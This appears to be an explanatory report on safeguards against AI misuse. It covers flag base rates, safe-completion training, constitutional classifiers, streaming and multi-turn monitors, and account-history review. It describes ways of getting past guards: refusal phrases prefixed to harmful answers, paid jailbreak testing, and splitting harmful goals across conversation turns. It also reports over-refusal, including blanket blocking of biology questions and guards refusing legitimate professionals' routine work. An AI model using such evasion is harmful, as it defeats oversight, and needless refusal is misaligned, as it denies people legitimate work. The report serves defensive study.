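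The users in the report's biology cases really were working scientists. They had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, but the company does not claim they intended harm. Some of their research could have helped develop either a treatment or a weapon, and Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work. It adds that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, so a filter tuned to blunt requests will tend to catch the less capable offenders.

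### The chance that a flagged request is harmful

Suppose that a share p of all requests is harmful, and that a guard has recall R and false-positive rate F. The guard then correctly flags a share pR of all requests and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)F. The chance that a flagged request is harmful is therefore

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

The table shows an example with a million requests, p = 0.001 and F = 0.01. The two recall values are close to what Karne measured for Qwen3Guard on indirect requests before and after retraining, but the value of p is invented.

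| | Recall of 26% | Recall of 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 260 | 890 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Chance that a flagged request is harmful | 2.5% | 8% |

Even the better guard flags about 11 harmless requests for each harmful one, so an operator who banned people after a single flag would mostly ban innocent users. Refusing the request does less damage, since an innocent user loses only one answer. Reviewing every flag from the better guard would avoid many mistakes, but it would take about 360 hours at two minutes per flag.

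Better recall more than triples the number of harmful requests caught but barely changes the number of flags. To make each flag more trustworthy, the operator has to reduce false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 0.05% and recall of 89%, the chance that a flag is correct rises to 64%. But if only one request in 100,000 is harmful, as may be true of the most serious dangers, that chance falls to under 2%.

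An operator can also base the response on the guard's confidence. In an example from *HaloGuard 1.0*, the operator blocks a request that the guard labels as cyber-abuse with high confidence, and sends a low-confidence case about regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

### Rewarding safe answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training avoids part of the problem by asking whether an answer would be dangerous, whoever receives it. Yuan and colleagues describe how the company used it for GPT-5:

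1. A model receives a request together with the safety policy for that subject, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers.
2. The model in training learns to produce the same reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. It learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without usable detail, and a polite refusal that offers alternatives.
3. The model then practises on more requests. One scoring model rates each answer's safety (s) and another its helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s.

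An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. These invented scores for the question about the locked e-mail account show the effect of multiplying.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way around the provider's security | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The provider's official recovery process | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

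The official process helps the student much more than the attacker, because the provider checks who owns the account. The model can therefore give both the same answer without guessing which one is asking.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy led the model to refuse requests that resembled a search for criminal advice. The model is now meant to judge whether an answer would make harm materially easier. It should still refuse someone who announces a plan to hurt people, even if the information is otherwise allowed.

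To measure the results, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model label each one using only its text. The model labelled prompts benign if they were clearly harmless, malicious if they stated or strongly implied a harmful aim, and dual-use otherwise. The researchers acknowledge that the model leaned towards the harsher label.

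A controlled comparison tested two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on other prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a reply that adds safety information scores 2, so more informative refusals could explain much of the gain.

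GPT-5 also gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method.

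Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers found that helpfulness improved more than safety. The evaluation compared different prompts grouped by apparent intent, so it does not show how much changing the tone of a single request still affects the answer.

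An honest user who gets only general guidance may explain why they need more. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models then become useful again. It compares conversations in which the user clarifies a harmless purpose with others in which the user only pushes back, and it also scores every reply for safety. The safety score matters because an attacker can give the same explanation as an honest user.

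### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Developers can use a separate classifier to check the answer instead of relying on the model's training. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and prohibited content. The versions discussed here cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The earlier design used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The second received only the answer, so it could miss harmful content whose meaning depended on the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer alongside the request as the model writes.

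Researchers paid people to look for ways to get past each system. The table shows the number of serious failures, defined as methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
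| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system needs little compute because a probe reads every exchange and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. When an exchange gets that second check, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, which worked better in the team's tests than either score alone.

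The evidence that the newer systems are more robust is stronger for all three together than for each one alone. Testers found two failures in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The earlier design's failure rate would have produced about four, so the difference could be luck. Across all three newer systems, that rate would have produced about 19 failures, but testers found 8. The test questions and payments also changed between some rounds.

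Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first published system. Their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from reading exchanges. A rate of 0.05% still means 500 refusals per million requests, and nearly all of these are mistakes if harmful requests are very rare.

False alarms become far more common when a classifier has to cover a broad subject. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered the possible harm catastrophic and could not yet block more selectively. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later reduced these interventions by about 85%. Flagged requests go to the less capable Opus 5 instead of being refused, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged still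 gets a somewhat weaker answer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

### AERIC and harm that develops during an answer

An answer can begin supportively and drift towards dangerous advice without using a hostile word. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for such cases that reads a model's activations while it writes a single answer. At each token, the monitor calculates

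g = f − αc + βr,

where f estimates whether harmful text is about to begin, c measures signs that the answer is supportive or cautious, and r measures how far the answer has moved from safe answers towards unsafe ones for the same kind of prompt. The weights α and β are positive. To avoid reacting to one odd token, the monitor averages each new score with earlier ones, giving the new score a weight of 0.3. It raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold.

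Counting the signs of support matters because a caring answer about a frightening subject can otherwise look dangerous. On a test set of harmful advice, adding c to f raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84, and adding r raised it to 0.86. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that reads the text as it appears, scored 0.82. On DiaSafety, a set of conversations where safety depends on context, AERIC scored 0.71 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.68, with overlapping margins of error. AERIC's clearer advantage is speed. It added 2.3% to the time taken to write an answer, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

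In another test, the developers allowed AERIC to raise false alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration examples. It flagged 64% of the harmful requests in HarmBench within 64 tokens with Qwen3-8B, and 47% with a Gemma model. If harmful requests are rare, nearly all alarms at this false-positive rate would be false. The other guards kept their own thresholds, so their much lower detection rates are not directly comparable.

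Most of the Qwen alarms came within the first eight tokens, when little of the answer had been written. The monitor was probably reacting largely to the request then, so the test is weak evidence that it can detect gradual drift. AERIC's developers present it as a warning signal and leave open whether a service should then stop the answer, ask a question or call in a person.

### Harmful answers that contain a refusal

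Guards that read answers can misjudge harmful ones because they treat refusal language as a sign of safety. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding each of three refusal phrases to the start of 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set. They counted a failure if any of the phrases changed a guard's verdict on an answer from harmful to harmless. WildGuard failed on 37.7% of the answers. Three control phrases that did not express refusal changed its verdict on only 0.7%, so added text alone does not explain the result. Smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

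Feng and colleagues then tested a repair that doesn't require retraining the whole guard. They found the internal parts that contributed most to the mistake and permanently switched them off. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the parts they examined. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%.

After the repair, the guards' average F1 on unaltered answers barely changed (75.3 to 75.0), and they could still recognise genuine refusals. Their recall rose by five points without raising F1, which suggests that they also flagged more harmless answers. One small guard still failed on 11.7% of the harmful answers. The repair and the main test used the same three phrases, so the average failure rate may be higher for refusals worded differently.

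### Following a conversation

Even a good guard can miss harm if it judges each exchange alone. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), users request a series of pictures whose hateful meaning emerges only when they are seen together. It reports that a monitor with access to the conversation caught most such attempts with very few false alarms. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that three open models usually responded safely at first, but the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% later in the conversation.

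In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested guards on 132 malicious and 146 harmless conversations with simulated users. Llama 3.1 gave harmful help with 10% of the malicious goals when the whole goal was in one request, and with 86% when the user worked towards it over several turns. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 0% and 14%.

The team's own monitor, TrajSafe, reads the conversation before each reply. It can stay silent or instruct the main model to ask about the user's purpose, limit the detail, suggest another goal or refuse. Its training reward is

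R = 0.5(1 − h) + 0.5c,

where h is the harmfulness of the conversation and c scores how sensibly the monitor intervened. For a harmless goal, c is 1 only if the monitor stays silent throughout. For a malicious goal, it is 1 after one or two interventions, 0 after none, and lower after more than two. The monitor never sees which kind of goal the user has, so it has to infer this from the conversation.

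The table shows the percentage of malicious conversations that produced harmful help and the percentage of harmless conversations in which the model refused something. Every guard's input included the earlier turns.

| Safeguard | Llama 3.1: harmful help | Llama 3.1: needless refusal | GPT-5-mini: harmful help | GPT-5-mini: needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3, requests only | 61 | 22 | 13 | 22 |
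| Llama Guard 3, requests and answers | 53 | 23 | 12 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, requests only | 30 | 55 | 6 | 53 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, requests and answers | 37 | 32 | 11 | 17 |
| TrajSafe | 10 | 12 | 1 | 15 |

When gpt-oss-safeguard read the answers, it was much less likely to cause needless refusals, but it also let more harm through. An operator would have to decide which error matters more. A flag from these guards only added a warning to the model's instructions, so a system that blocked flagged answers could give different results.

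TrajSafe did better on both measures, although its training scenarios came from the same sources. On an unrelated set of harmful tasks, Llama 3.1 gave harmful help in 15% of conversations with TrajSafe and 33% with the best version of gpt-oss-safeguard. TrajSafe made each turn 34% slower, compared with 90% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

This test used WildGuard to classify answers as harmful or safe. In the study by Feng and colleagues, WildGuard misclassified answers because of refusal phrases more often than any other guard. TrajSafe also encourages cautious, partial answers, so WildGuard may have counted some harmful answers that contained a refusal as safe.

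### The costs of using account history

Some offenders split their work across conversations, and only a longer record would show how the pieces connect. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team developing software for armed drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so a review of any one of them would have found nothing about weapons.

A record can also make repeated flags look more convincing than they are. Suppose one user in a thousand is an attacker, and a guard has a recall of 26% and a false-positive rate of 1%. One flag raises the chance that a user is an attacker to 2.5%. A second flag would raise it to 40% if the guard's errors were independent. These errors are seldom independent in practice, because a toxicologist whose normal work sets off the guard on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI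 threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt legitimate professionals doing routine work. A system that counted flags would treat these people as the most suspicious.

Human investigation can correct some of these errors, but it exposes more private material. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic now keeps queries to Fable for 30 days to detect misuse, which may put off users who care about privacy. Exempting some customers from storage can make misuse harder to detect. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform hid its users' requests by sending them through a service that kept no data.

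A single company's records are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders seldom use only one platform and may use several AI models. The platform in the biology case sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse, and its operator was back within days of Anthropic's ban. Sharing records between companies would fill some of the gaps, but it would also spread any false accusation.

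Anthropic now argues that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Verifying users would expose people who lie about their profession and let more specialists with honest aims do their work. It would not settle every case, because the virologists Anthropic investigated had real scientific jobs.
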